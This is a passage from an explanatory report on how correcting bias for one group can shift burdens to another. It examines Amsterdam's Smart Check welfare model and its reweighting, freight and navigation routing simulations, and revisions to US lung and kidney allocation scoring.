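| Flagged, worth investigating | 20.9% | 35.4% |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 26.1% | 24.3% |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 39.3% | 22.6% |
| **Selection rate** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **False positive rate** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **False discovery rate** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The false positive shares, in the second row, differ by a factor of 1.29, which matches the reported 30%. The false positive rates differ by a factor of 1.70. The false discovery rate, by contrast, was higher for Dutch applicants, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

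The model was also weak. It correctly classified 58.0% of non-Dutch applicants, while a rule that flagged all of them would have been right for 59.7%.

Equalising the false positive share would have left the false positive rates unequal. In these data, 53.0% of Dutch applications and 40.3% of non-Dutch ones were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would have been 25.9% for Dutch applicants and 34.0% for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

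By the table's figures, 47.0% of Dutch applications and 59.7% of non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. These rates are close to those in the training data and far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged. The table is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would have flagged.

### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality. It used reweighting, which leaves the training records unchanged but gives some more weight than others. Training multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight, so errors on records with larger weights affect the model more.

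*fairmodels* (2021) describes the standard version, by Kamiran and Calders. For each combination of group and label, the weight is the share of records expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual share:

weight = (share in the group × share with the label) / share with both

Suppose there are 1,000 past investigations, of which 510 (51%) have the label "worth investigating". The figures are invented:

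| Nationality | Records | Worth investigating | Weight | Not worth investigating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 600 | 270 | 1.13 | 330 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western | 400 | 240 | 0.85 | 160 | 1.23 |

If nationality and label were unrelated, 51% of the 600 Western records, or 306, would be worth investigating. The actual number is 270, so each of those 270 records gets a weight of 306/270, or 1.13. With all four weights applied, 51% of each group is worth investigating, and the model is less likely to treat features associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk.

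Amsterdam moved the weights in the same directions as the standard formula. It gave more weight to Western applicants who were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who were not, and less weight to the other two groups. The standard formula is designed to equalise selection rates, but the city used a different criterion, so meeting one would not guarantee meeting the other.

On the pre-pilot data, the correction made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost the same and largely removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

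The difference in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it argues that this kind of trade-off is mathematically guaranteed whenever the groups have different base rates. Chouldechova's result shows that certain measures cannot all be equal, but narrowing one gap need not widen another. A perfect model, for example, would have no false positives in either group, so the gaps in the false positive rate and the false discovery rate would both be zero. The gap in selection rates would fall from 18.5 points to 12.7, the difference in base rates.

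### The gap for parents

The direct evidence of displacement concerns parents. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the difference grew after reweighting. The gap in false positive rates by nationality narrowed on the same pre-pilot applications, so the case meets the definition of displacement.

A city spokesperson told the journalists that Amsterdam's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the change because it asked for results on eight groupings: sex, three age limits, Dutch nationality, Western nationality, and full-time and part-time parenthood.

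Reweighting by nationality might also affect parents. In the invented example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 records belong to parents, and 150 of those parents have a Western nationality. Eighty of the Western parents and 30 of the non-Western ones are worth investigating. Before reweighting, 55% of parents and 50% of everyone else are worth investigating. With the weights from the table, the shares become 57.2% and 49.4%, so the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 7.8. This happens because most of the parents are Western, and the weights make Western records count for more if they are worth investigating and for less if they are not.

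Smart Check did not use parenthood as a feature, but its inputs included information about housing, which may differ between families and people living alone. It is unknown whether this happened in Amsterdam. Testing it would require the training records, or at least counts of parents by nationality group and label.

The evidence has other limits. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports knew of no earlier arrangement like this (*The Limits of Ethical AI*). The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone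 had altered the numbers.

Its written account gives the direction of the change for parents, but not its size or whether it could be due to chance. With eight groupings to compare, at least one gap could easily widen a little by chance. The finding is also based on the false positive rate, not the false positive share that the city had chosen. Although it is good evidence that a side effect went unnoticed, it is weak evidence of how much that effect would have harmed parents.

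### The live pilot

The city then tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports reports that the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. An enforcement officer checked each application the model flagged before any full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on benefits.

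The corrected model had different biases. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

In the pre-pilot data, reweighting left the sex gap much the same, with men still more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap reversed only when the city used the model on new applicants, so the result for women was probably not displacement. The reversal by nationality wasn't displacement either, because nationality was the attribute the city had targeted.

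Far fewer of the new applications than of the earlier ones were probably worth investigating, but this alone would not explain the reversal by nationality. Suppose the reweighted model had false positive rates of 25.9% for Dutch applicants and 34.0% for the others, as in the calculation above, and that only 7% of each group's new applications were worth investigating. The false positive shares would then be 24% and 32%. The gap would have reopened against non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot it reopened against Dutch applicants. Something else must have changed, such as the kinds of people applying or how investigators judged them.

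Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low, because the pilot produced many more false positives relative to false negatives. It regards this as easy to fix and treats the bias as a separate puzzle. But the two may be connected, because the direction of a gap can depend on the cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all submit correct applications. If 18 men and 22 women score above 0.56, but 9 men and 5 women score above 0.70, the lower cut-off wrongly flags more women and the higher one wrongly flags more men.

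Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, that probability would be about 4%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged and how many applicants were women.

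The city gave Lighthouse Reports results for both versions of the model. But the written account compares the reweighted model in the pilot with the original model in the pre-pilot, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from reweighting.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. But he and others on the team did not think this was reason enough to abandon it, and wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

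The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, discussed with a colleague whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person.

The Algorithm Register entry marks the model as out of use. It still includes a claim, made before the pilot results, that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality.

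### Was the attempt a mistake?

Some critics had opposed the system from the start. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure excludes honest mistakes, which Smart Check also screened for and which can leave people in debt too. The objection to screening everyone would apply even to an unbiased model, so a better correction would not have answered it.

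Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to the correction, warning that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. The result for parents supports his general point that a correction for one group can miss or harm another. His specific warning remains untested because the eight groupings that Lighthouse Reports requested each cover only one characteristic.

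Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. It argues that technical corrections cannot remove bias because the bias comes from society and the choice of what to predict, as well as from the data. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism also urged the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

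Smart Check gives this position some support, because Amsterdam consulted experts and tested for bias but still ended up with a biased system. But it was a single short pilot of a model with poor labels and probably the wrong cut-off, so it can't show that every such correction would fail.

When the pilot ended, the city returned to decisions by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, defended the attempt, saying that stopping was a choice in favour of a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, also defended it, asking why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff, whose biases nobody had tried to correct systematically.

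The pilot did not show which process was fairer, which weakens this argument. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city unable to compare the two. The comparison before the pilot favoured the reweighted model, but the model's biases then changed.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, said that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has biases. The city planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion,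 to find out whether bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also show how often each group's cases contain problems, whether or not caseworkers suspect them. Smart Check's training data could not show this.

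## Does routing traffic away from one group burden another?

When a city keeps trucks off one street, they usually take another. Routing is therefore an allocation problem, like the college's. The number of trips is roughly fixed, and a rule determines which streets carry them. The rule mostly allocates burdens, such as noise, pollution, danger and delay, and many of the people who bear them are not travelling.

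Moving traffic away from one neighbourhood can change who suffers and also leave the region better or worse off overall, even if the number of trips stays the same. A detour adds miles, and the same truck does more harm beside a school than beside a warehouse.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

Transport researchers distinguish two ways of spreading drivers over a road network. In user equilibrium, each driver takes the quickest route given what everyone else does. All the routes in use between two places then take the same time, and no unused route is quicker. In system-optimal routing, a planner assigns routes to minimise drivers' total travel time, even if some drivers could save time by switching.

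Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, write the two objectives as:

- User equilibrium: minimise Σₐ ∫₀^fₐ cₐ(s) ds
- System optimum: minimise Σₐ fₐ cₐ(fₐ)

Here fₐ is the number of vehicles on road a, and cₐ(s) is the time the road takes when it carries s vehicles. The second sum is total travel time. The first reaches its minimum exactly when no driver can gain by switching routes. The model uses a standard formula for travel time, c₀(1 + 0.15(f/C)⁴), where c₀ is the time on an empty road and C is its capacity. A road at capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long.

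An invented example with a simpler formula shows how the two objectives treat people beside the road. Every hour, 1,000 drivers travel between two towns. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 vehicles on it. The other road, through a village, always takes 20 minutes.

| | Vehicles on main road | Time | Vehicles through village | Time | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
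| User equilibrium | 1,000 | 20 min | 0 | 20 min | 20 min |
| System optimum | 500 | 15 min | 500 | 20 min | 17.5 min |

The planner's solution saves half the drivers five minutes and slows no driver down, but 500 vehicles an hour now pass through the village, and neither objective includes the effect on the villagers.

### Keeping trucks out of disadvantaged areas

*Cargo Routing and Disadvantaged Communities* (Jaller, Pahwa and Zhang, 2021) comes closest to examining a correction for a protected attribute. It simulates freight traffic on the roads of six Southern California counties, including Los Angeles and its port. The researchers identified disadvantaged areas with CalEnviroScreen, a state index that combines pollution with population characteristics, though a high score is not itself a protected attribute.

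They first tested eco-routing, in which each truck takes the route with the lowest emissions. It made little difference to the region's total emissions, because 95% of the traffic is cars. But in Southeast Los Angeles, a disadvantaged area, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 5.1% higher than when trucks took the cheapest route, and emissions of particulate matter were 17.8% higher.

The researchers then modelled two virtual fences around disadvantaged areas and charged trucks a fee for driving inside them. In the model's equilibrium, a truck uses a route only if no other is cheaper, so a high enough fee diverts every truck that has a cheaper way round. One fence surrounded Southeast Los Angeles, and the other covered the 10% of census tracts with the highest index scores, which are scattered across the region. A real fence of that kind might be impractical, but the researchers wanted to test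 an extreme case.

| | Southeast Los Angeles | Highest-scoring tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks otherwise choose | The cheapest route | The fastest route |
| Nitrogen oxides inside the fence | Down about 74% | Down 84% |
| Nitrogen oxides elsewhere | More than doubled on 14% of road links | Rose in 42% of tracts |
| Regional total, under any truck routing rule | Up by at most 0.83% | Up by 1% to 5% |

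(The study's summary gives the reduction inside the fences as up to 70%, which is lower than either detailed figure.)

The fence around Southeast Los Angeles increased nitrogen oxides tenfold on 4.4% of road links. A tenfold increase can be small in absolute terms, as when a street goes from one truck a day to ten. But some of the increases were in tracts that border Southeast Los Angeles.

Because the simulated trips still had to take place, the fences were bound to push trucks somewhere else. On average, they did not push them into other disadvantaged areas, at least as measured by the index. Outside the fences, the change in a tract's emissions had no clear relation to its index score. With the larger fence, emissions even fell slightly in the more disadvantaged of the remaining tracts, though the drop was not statistically significant.

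Jaller and colleagues describe the increase elsewhere as "equitable" because, at any index score, a tract whose emissions rose has a counterpart whose emissions fell by as much. That description is too favourable, since people in the first tract get no benefit from cleaner air in the second. The study also compares tracts only by their overall score, so it cannot show whether the burden shifted between ethnic or age groups. It measures vehicle emissions on each road rather than the pollution people nearby breathe.

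### More cars inside the fence

With fewer trucks inside the fence, the roads there were faster, so car drivers looking for the quickest route switched to them. Total vehicle miles and hours inside the fence could therefore rise slightly, even as most emissions fell.

Nitrogen oxides fell the most inside the fences and carbon monoxide fell the least, because trucks and cars emit them in different amounts. By the study's formulas, a truck at 40 miles per hour emits about 50 times as much nitrogen oxide per hour as a car, so replacing trucks with cars removes most of it. A car emits slightly more carbon monoxide than a truck at that speed. Someone who judged the policy only by nitrogen oxides would overestimate how much it reduced other pollutants and miss any increase in congestion.

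Similarly, eco-routing can increase the emissions it is meant to reduce. At some levels of car traffic, sending trucks along the routes with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions increased the region's total, because car emissions rose by more than truck emissions fell.

### Equal pollution and lower health costs

Jaller and colleagues also describe an earlier study that came closer to using a fairness criterion. In 1998, Benedek and Rilett simulated routing traffic so that the main residential corridors would receive equal amounts of carbon monoxide. This equalised the distribution but increased total pollution. The result resembles levelling down, although a higher total doesn't show that every corridor became worse off.

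Another approach is to route trucks to minimise public health costs. Dennis-Bauer, Pahwa and Jaller (2026), in *Explicit consideration of human exposure to minimize freight routing impacts*, did this by extending the earlier traffic model with a model of how pollution spreads. Health costs were 29% lower and travel times 10.9% higher than in the next-lowest scenarios. The benefits were uneven, with some communities bearing a heavier burden of fine particles and others a lighter burden of ozone.

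Adding fences around sensitive populations raised both travel times and health costs. The comparison was with trucks already routed to avoid harm to health, so the fences mostly removed options. Fences could still improve on ordinary routing, which doesn't take health into account. But the result suggests that protecting a chosen group can harm other people more than it helps the group, which a count of emissions alone might not show.

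### Schools and neighbourhoods in San Jose

Kuncheria and colleagues looked at a wider range of effects. They simulated about 19 million trips a day in the San Francisco Bay Area under three routing rules: user equilibrium, a system optimum for travel time, and a system optimum for fuel use. None of these rules is designed to promote fairness.

In San Jose, disadvantaged communities have 32% of the population but carry about 40% of the traffic under user equilibrium, partly because many are near highways. The researchers identified these communities using eight factors, including ethnicity, income and disability.

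Routing for the lowest total travel time reduced daily traffic in these communities from 7.28 million vehicle miles to 7.14 million. Traffic also fell across the city, so the communities' share fell only from 38.5% to 38.1%. This helps explain why the paper reports a reduction in one passage and "no significant change" in the proportion in another.

A group's share of traffic delay can also fall while its total delay rises. Under fuel-based routing, the hours of delay on the communities' roads rose by 31%, but their share of the city's traffic delay fell from 54% to 39% because delay elsewhere rose even more.

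The results for schools were worse. The researchers counted a school as exposed if a road within 250 metres carried more than 25,000 vehicles a day, and as a minority school if at least 75% of its pupils belonged to an ethnic minority. Under user equilibrium, minority schools made up 41% of exposed schools, compared with 22% of all schools in San Jose. Both system-optimal rules raised their share of exposed schools by at least five percentage points.

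The share is a poor measure of the gap, because it doesn't show how likely each kind of school is to be exposed. The paper's other figures imply that San Jose has about 54 minority schools and 190 others, which gives these approximate rates:

| Routing rule | Exposed schools | Minority schools among them | Minority schools exposed | Other schools exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 22 | 9 (41%) | 17% | 7% |
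| System optimum, travel time | 25 | 12 (48%) | 22% | 7% |
| System optimum, fuel | 50 | 23 (46%) | 43% | 14% |

By the paper's measure, time-based routing was slightly worse for minority schools than fuel-based routing. But the gap in exposure rates between minority schools and other schools grew from about 10 points to 28 under fuel-based routing, and only to 15 under time-based routing.

The time-based result depends on very few schools. The number of exposed minority schools rose by three, while the number of other exposed schools stayed the same. If one of those three had not been a minority school, the minority share would have been 44% instead of 48%. A small increase in traffic can also push a school over the threshold.

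The fuel-based result involves more schools but is probably exaggerated. To save fuel, the model moved traffic from highways to local roads, which raised the share of traffic on residential streets from 4% to 11%. But its estimate of fuel use is based only on the average speed on each road, so it leaves out the extra fuel that drivers burn by stopping and starting on local streets.

Fuel-based routing also cut the estimated number of highway accidents in San Jose from 4,793 a year to 170. Much of the traffic had moved to other roads, for which the researchers had no accident model, though they acknowledge that they need one. Without it, the safety measure improves whenever traffic leaves the highways, even if total accidents increase.

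None of this is displacement as defined earlier, because the rules targeted time and fuel rather than a gap between groups. But a city that audited only traffic in disadvantaged communities would conclude that time-based routing had helped, and would miss that a larger share of its minority schools were now near busy roads.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. The journal version, Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2023), *Socially-aware evaluation framework for transportation*, compares disadvantaged communities' share of traffic with their share of the road network instead of their share of the population. By that measure, they carried disproportionate traffic in all four cities studied, under every rule. The earlier version, which used population, reported disproportionate traffic in only three.

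### Navigation services and main roads

Today's navigation services cannot impose a system optimum, because drivers are free to ignore their advice. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) therefore assume that each service tries to find a good route for the individual driver. They requested routes in Florence, Milan and Rome from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, then simulated morning traffic, varying the share of drivers who followed those routes from none to all.

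As more drivers followed the advice, traffic converged on fewer roads. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments that anyone used was 12% to 14% lower in Florence, 4% to 7% lower in Milan and 10% to 14% lower in Rome. Highways and major arterial roads, about 6% of the network, took on a much larger share of carbon dioxide emissions:

| | No drivers using navigation | All drivers using navigation |
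|---|---|---|
| Florence | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Milan | 9.9% | 26.4% |
| Rome | 26.0% | 33.7% |

Carbon dioxide itself does little local harm, but in these simulations it rose and fell almost exactly in step with nitrogen oxides, particulate matter and noise.

Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that this could deepen social inequality, because people who live near major roads, often on the edge of a city, would have more pollution and noise. They did not measure who lives there, so the effect on poorer residents remains a hypothesis. Main roads can also be the least harmful place for traffic if few people live beside them.

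The size of the shift also depends on how drivers behave without navigation. In the main simulations, these drivers chose routes as if each road took a random multiple, between one and five, of its real travel time. This sends many of them down minor roads. If real drivers without navigation already prefer main roads, the services cause a smaller shift than the table suggests. The researchers got similar results with maximum multiples of three and seven, but did not report a test with less random drivers.

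In San Jose, the burden moved in the opposite direction, as system-optimal routing put more traffic on residential streets. People on main roads bear the burden when a routing rule concentrates traffic, and people on quiet roads bear it when the rule spreads traffic out. Which is fairer depends on who lives on each kind of road and how much traffic they already have.

### Cleaner air for the driver

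A navigation service could also try to protect its users' health. *Modeling the Travel Time—Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (Avci, Bao and colleagues, 2026) mapped fine particles from traffic on New York City's streets and searched for routes on which travellers would breathe in less. It defined exposure on each road as the particle concentration multiplied by the time spent there. For the median trip, the cleanest route had 42% less exposure than the fastest route and took 28% longer.

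The cleaner routes tend to use local streets instead of highways. In Manhattan, pollution on one street can be at least twice as high as on the next parallel street, so a small detour can greatly reduce the traveller's exposure. The calculation does not include the exposure of people who live on the cleaner street.

It also assumes that pollution and travel times stay the same when people change routes. That is reasonable for one driver but not for thousands, because a street is often clean because few people drive on it. Suppose two parallel streets carry 900 and 100 cars an hour, and pollution is proportional to traffic. One driver who moves to the quiet street breathes almost 90% less pollution for each minute of driving. If 400 drivers move, both streets carry 500 cars an hour and are equally polluted. Pollution has then fallen by 44% on the busy street and risen fivefold on the quiet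 one.

This would be a typical proxy failure, since low pollution indicates a good route only until a service sends everyone there. It would not necessarily be unfair to residents, because if the people on the busy street were poorer, the change would narrow the gap in pollution exposure between rich and poor. Avci and colleagues say that predicting the effects of mass adoption would require an equilibrium model, and they leave both that model and the question of equity to future research.

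### Real roads and deployed services

All of these results come from simulations, but some cities divert real traffic. London's low-traffic neighbourhoods close residential streets to through traffic, which may then use the main roads around them. New York's congestion charge, a toll for driving into the centre of Manhattan, gives some truck drivers a reason to avoid the area, including by going through the South Bronx. Traffic counts before and after such a scheme are not enough to show displacement, because traffic also changes with the economy, roadworks and the price of fuel. A convincing test would compare the affected roads with similar roads elsewhere, and establish who lives beside the affected roads.

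No deployed navigation service is known to optimise a fairness criterion. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, Bing Maps minimises travel time, Mapbox tries to avoid slowdowns, and TomTom offers the fastest route or a compromise between time and either distance or fuel. They could find no description of Google Maps' aims. Safe Routes Partnership, an American non-profit, notes that navigation apps use proprietary algorithms, so outsiders cannot rule out that a service considers the effects on neighbourhoods without saying so.

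Researchers have proposed routing systems that would shift traffic from some regions to others. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Fair and Efficient Urban Traffic Optimization* (Shit and Subudhi, 2025) describes a system that penalises unequal traffic between regions, tested on a traffic dataset from Los Angeles. The system measures traffic relative to each road's capacity, so a region of wide roads could have far more vehicles than a region of narrow ones and still count as equally treated.

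A routing service would also risk losing users to a competitor if it sent them on longer routes to spare other people's neighbourhoods. The fee in the truck simulation avoids this problem because it makes the longer route cheaper for the driver.

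## What do changes to organ allocation rules show?

A donated organ usually goes to one patient. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs. When an organ becomes available, a computer scores each compatible candidate under these rules and ranks them. The candidate with the most points gets the first offer, and if the hospital declines it, the offer moves down the list. Giving one group extra points doesn't create more organs, so that group's gains are other patients' losses unless the number of transplants rises.

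OPTN also monitors what happens after it changes a rule, so its predictions can be compared with the results.

### How the lung score treats blood type

Until March 2023, OPTN sorted lung candidates into classes and generally offered lungs to people with the donor's own blood type before people with a different but compatible one. It then replaced the classes with a single score out of 100. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, lists the parts:

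- 25 points for medical urgency, based on expected survival without a transplant;
- 25 for expected survival after a transplant;
- 15 for biological traits that make a donor hard to find, with 5 each for blood type, height and antibodies against other people's tissue;
- 25 for patient access, with 20 for children and 5 for people who once donated an organ;
- 10 for efficient placement, which favours hospitals near the donor.

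One aim was to give hard-to-match patients more chances. People with blood type O can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, who made up half of all lung donors in 2019. Patients with other blood types can accept type O lungs too, so type O candidates have the fewest donors and the most competition for them.

The score gave them very little help. If x is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for a candidate, the formula for blood type points was:

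5 × (100^x − 1) / 99

Only someone incompatible with every donor would get all 5 points for blood type. Type O patients, who are incompatible with half of donors, get 0.455 points out of a total score of 100. The new score had also dropped the priority for identical blood types, which had kept most type O lungs for type O patients.

### What the simulation missed

OPTN's lung committee had considered giving blood type more weight. But *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant* (Wey, Miller and colleagues, 2021) predicted that transplant rates for type O candidates would rise under every version of the score, and the committee feared that extra points would put other blood types at a disadvantage.

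According to Swanner, lung transplants for type O patients fell from 308 in the three months before the allocation rules changed to 276 in the three months after, while transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O patients were about half of the candidates in both periods, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O patients were also more urgent cases than other patients when they received transplants, though not when they joined the list.

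The simulation allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the extra type O transplants it predicted included incompatible ones that surgeons would almost never perform. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains that the live system screened out incompatible donors.

Such simulators generate a stream of patients and donors, rank the patients under the proposed rules, and use a statistical model to predict which offers hospitals will accept. In *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) criticise the official lung simulator because it is available to the public only as a black box. That makes an error like this one harder for outsiders to find.

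Some of the loss to type O patients was an intended trade-off. To reduce deaths on the waiting list, the new score let very urgent patients with other blood types go ahead of less urgent type O patients. The fall in type O transplants was unforeseen, and it was observed rather than simulated. It doesn't fit the definition of displacement very well, because it was mainly a failure to correct a disadvantage, blood type, that the score was meant to reduce.

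### Who gained from the revised points

In September 2023, OPTN rescaled x to equal 1 for type O and replaced the formula with 5 × (25^x − 1) / 24.

| Blood type | Compatible donors | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.46 | 5.00 |
| B | 62% | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| A | 86% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a type O candidate and a type A candidate compete for a type O lung. The type O candidate has 30 points from the rest of the score, and the type A candidate has 32. Under the March rules, the type A candidate wins by 32.05 to 30.46. Under the September rules, the type O candidate wins by 35.00 to 32.30.

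The committee chose this formula over one that also gave type O 5 points but gave types A and B more points than the chosen formula did, because the alternative was estimated to raise the median distance between donor and hospital to 467 nautical miles. The estimate for the chosen formula was 409 nautical miles, close to the median of 417 observed in the first three months.

*Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) compares three periods of about three months each. The table gives the number of transplants in each period and, in brackets, the rate per 100 patient-years of waiting (for example, 100 people waiting for a year).

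| Blood type | Old system | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 306 (255) | 320 (216) | 357 (243) |
| A | 263 (329) | 282 (422) | 273 (452) |
| B | 76 (339) | 106 (558) | 85 (471) |
| AB | 22 (375) | 28 (939) | 24 (1,096) |

Whether the revision worked depends on the blood type and on whether success is measured by the number of transplants or the rate. Type O patients had more transplants than under the old system, but their rate fell slightly because more of them were waiting. Type A patients had fewer transplants, but their rate rose because fewer of them were waiting. The difference between the two groups' rates hardly changed, from 206 to 209.

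Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in a more careful analysis, *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*. After adjusting for urgency, height, hospital and other factors, they found that the revision raised the transplant rate for type O candidates by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%) and did not significantly change the rate for any other blood type.

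The researchers also estimated what would have happened if OPTN had used the revised points from the start. Over about six and a half months, type O patients would have had 58 more transplants, type A patients 48 or 49 fewer, and type B patients 9 or 10 fewer. These gains and losses cancel out because the researchers held the total number of transplants constant. They didn't hold deaths constant, but the total still stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.1 more among type A patients. By this estimate, the correction distributed deaths more equally but didn't prevent any overall. The trade-off was intended, and the evidence that it harmed type A patients comes from modelling.

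The difference in transplant rates between the tallest and shortest candidates also shrank after the revision, although the revision didn't target it. But points for height still follow the original steep curve and go mostly to extremely short people. In 2024, candidates under 150 cm had a higher transplant rate than those between 150 and 160 cm, who had the highest death rate of any height group. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues suggest in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that the 150–160 cm group has similar trouble finding donors but gets much less help.

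### The gap two years later

By October 2025, candidates of every blood type had higher transplant rates than under the old system, but type O had gained the least, so the gap had widened (OPTN, 2025). In 2024, the rate was 271 transplants per 100 patient-years for type O and 908 for type AB. Valapour and colleagues caution that such a difference is unfair only if equally sick patients have unequal access.

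Some of the patients with other blood types who received type O lungs were not very urgent cases, so not all of the loss to type O patients helped save the sickest. The lung committee planned to revise the blood type points again. In November 2025, however, OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut all other weights in proportion, which leaves 4.72 points for blood type (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*). The board wanted to stop organs going to patients out of order. ISHLT (2026), a society of heart and lung transplant specialists, objected that OPTN made the change without completing modelling that the lung committee had requested, and that it could harm type O patients. This objection rests on analyses made before the change took effect in May 2026, not on observed results.

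Blood types are unevenly distributed across ethnic groups, although blood type is not a protected attribute. *ABO and RhD blood group antigen frequencies in patients and blood donors* (Allen, Bakhtary and colleagues, 2026) reports type O in 48.8% of 7.4 million US blood donors. *Epidemiological Profiles of Foreign-Born and US-Born Hispanic Blood Donors* (James, Josephson and colleagues, 2012) reports it in 57.6% of foreign-born and 52.0% of US-born Hispanic donors in Atlanta.

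Suppose two groups of lung candidates had type O shares of 57.6% and 48.8% and were otherwise alike. Based on the first three months of the original score, the first group's shortfall in transplants per candidate relative to the second would have grown from about 1.5% to about 5%. This shows how a blood type rule could widen an ethnic gap, but not that it did. The type O shares come from blood donors, who may differ from lung candidates, and Lyden and colleagues did not include ethnicity in their model. Black candidates had the lowest lung transplant rate of any ethnic group in 2024, but this had been true for several years, so the new score can't be the only reason.

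### Kidneys and time on dialysis

OPTN's 2014 kidney rules targeted an ethnic gap more directly. Kidney allocation depends heavily on waiting time, which used to start when a hospital put the patient on the list. Doctors tended to refer Black and Hispanic patients, women and poorer people later. The new rules count from the start of dialysis, the treatment that replaces failing kidneys, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If two patients start dialysis in the same month and join the list after three months and three years, the first used to be 33 months ahead. Now their waiting time is equal, which helps the second patient and disadvantages the first.

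Another part of the rules favours some patients partly by age. Candidates in the top 20% for expected survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest. Age is one of the factors in the survival estimate, so older patients were bound to lose access to some of the best kidneys. That was an intended trade-off to get more years of life from the same organs.

Ethnic gaps shrank after the change but did not disappear. Transplant rates soon rose among Black patients and other minorities, and the gap between Hispanic and White candidates narrowed at first. But *Structural Barriers Underlying Kidney and Liver Transplant Inequity in Hispanic Americans* cites an analysis of 290,763 candidates between 2015 and 2023, in which Latino candidates received kidneys from deceased donors at 0.73 times the rate of comparable White candidates.

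*Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* gives the share of listed candidates who had a kidney transplant within five years:

| Ethnic group | Transplant within five years |
|---|---|
| White | 75.9% |
| Black | 58.1% |
| Hispanic | 58.1% |
| Asian | 56.4% |

These figures include kidneys from living donors, often relatives, which the 2014 rules do not cover. Even equal rules for deceased donors' kidneys could therefore leave a gap.

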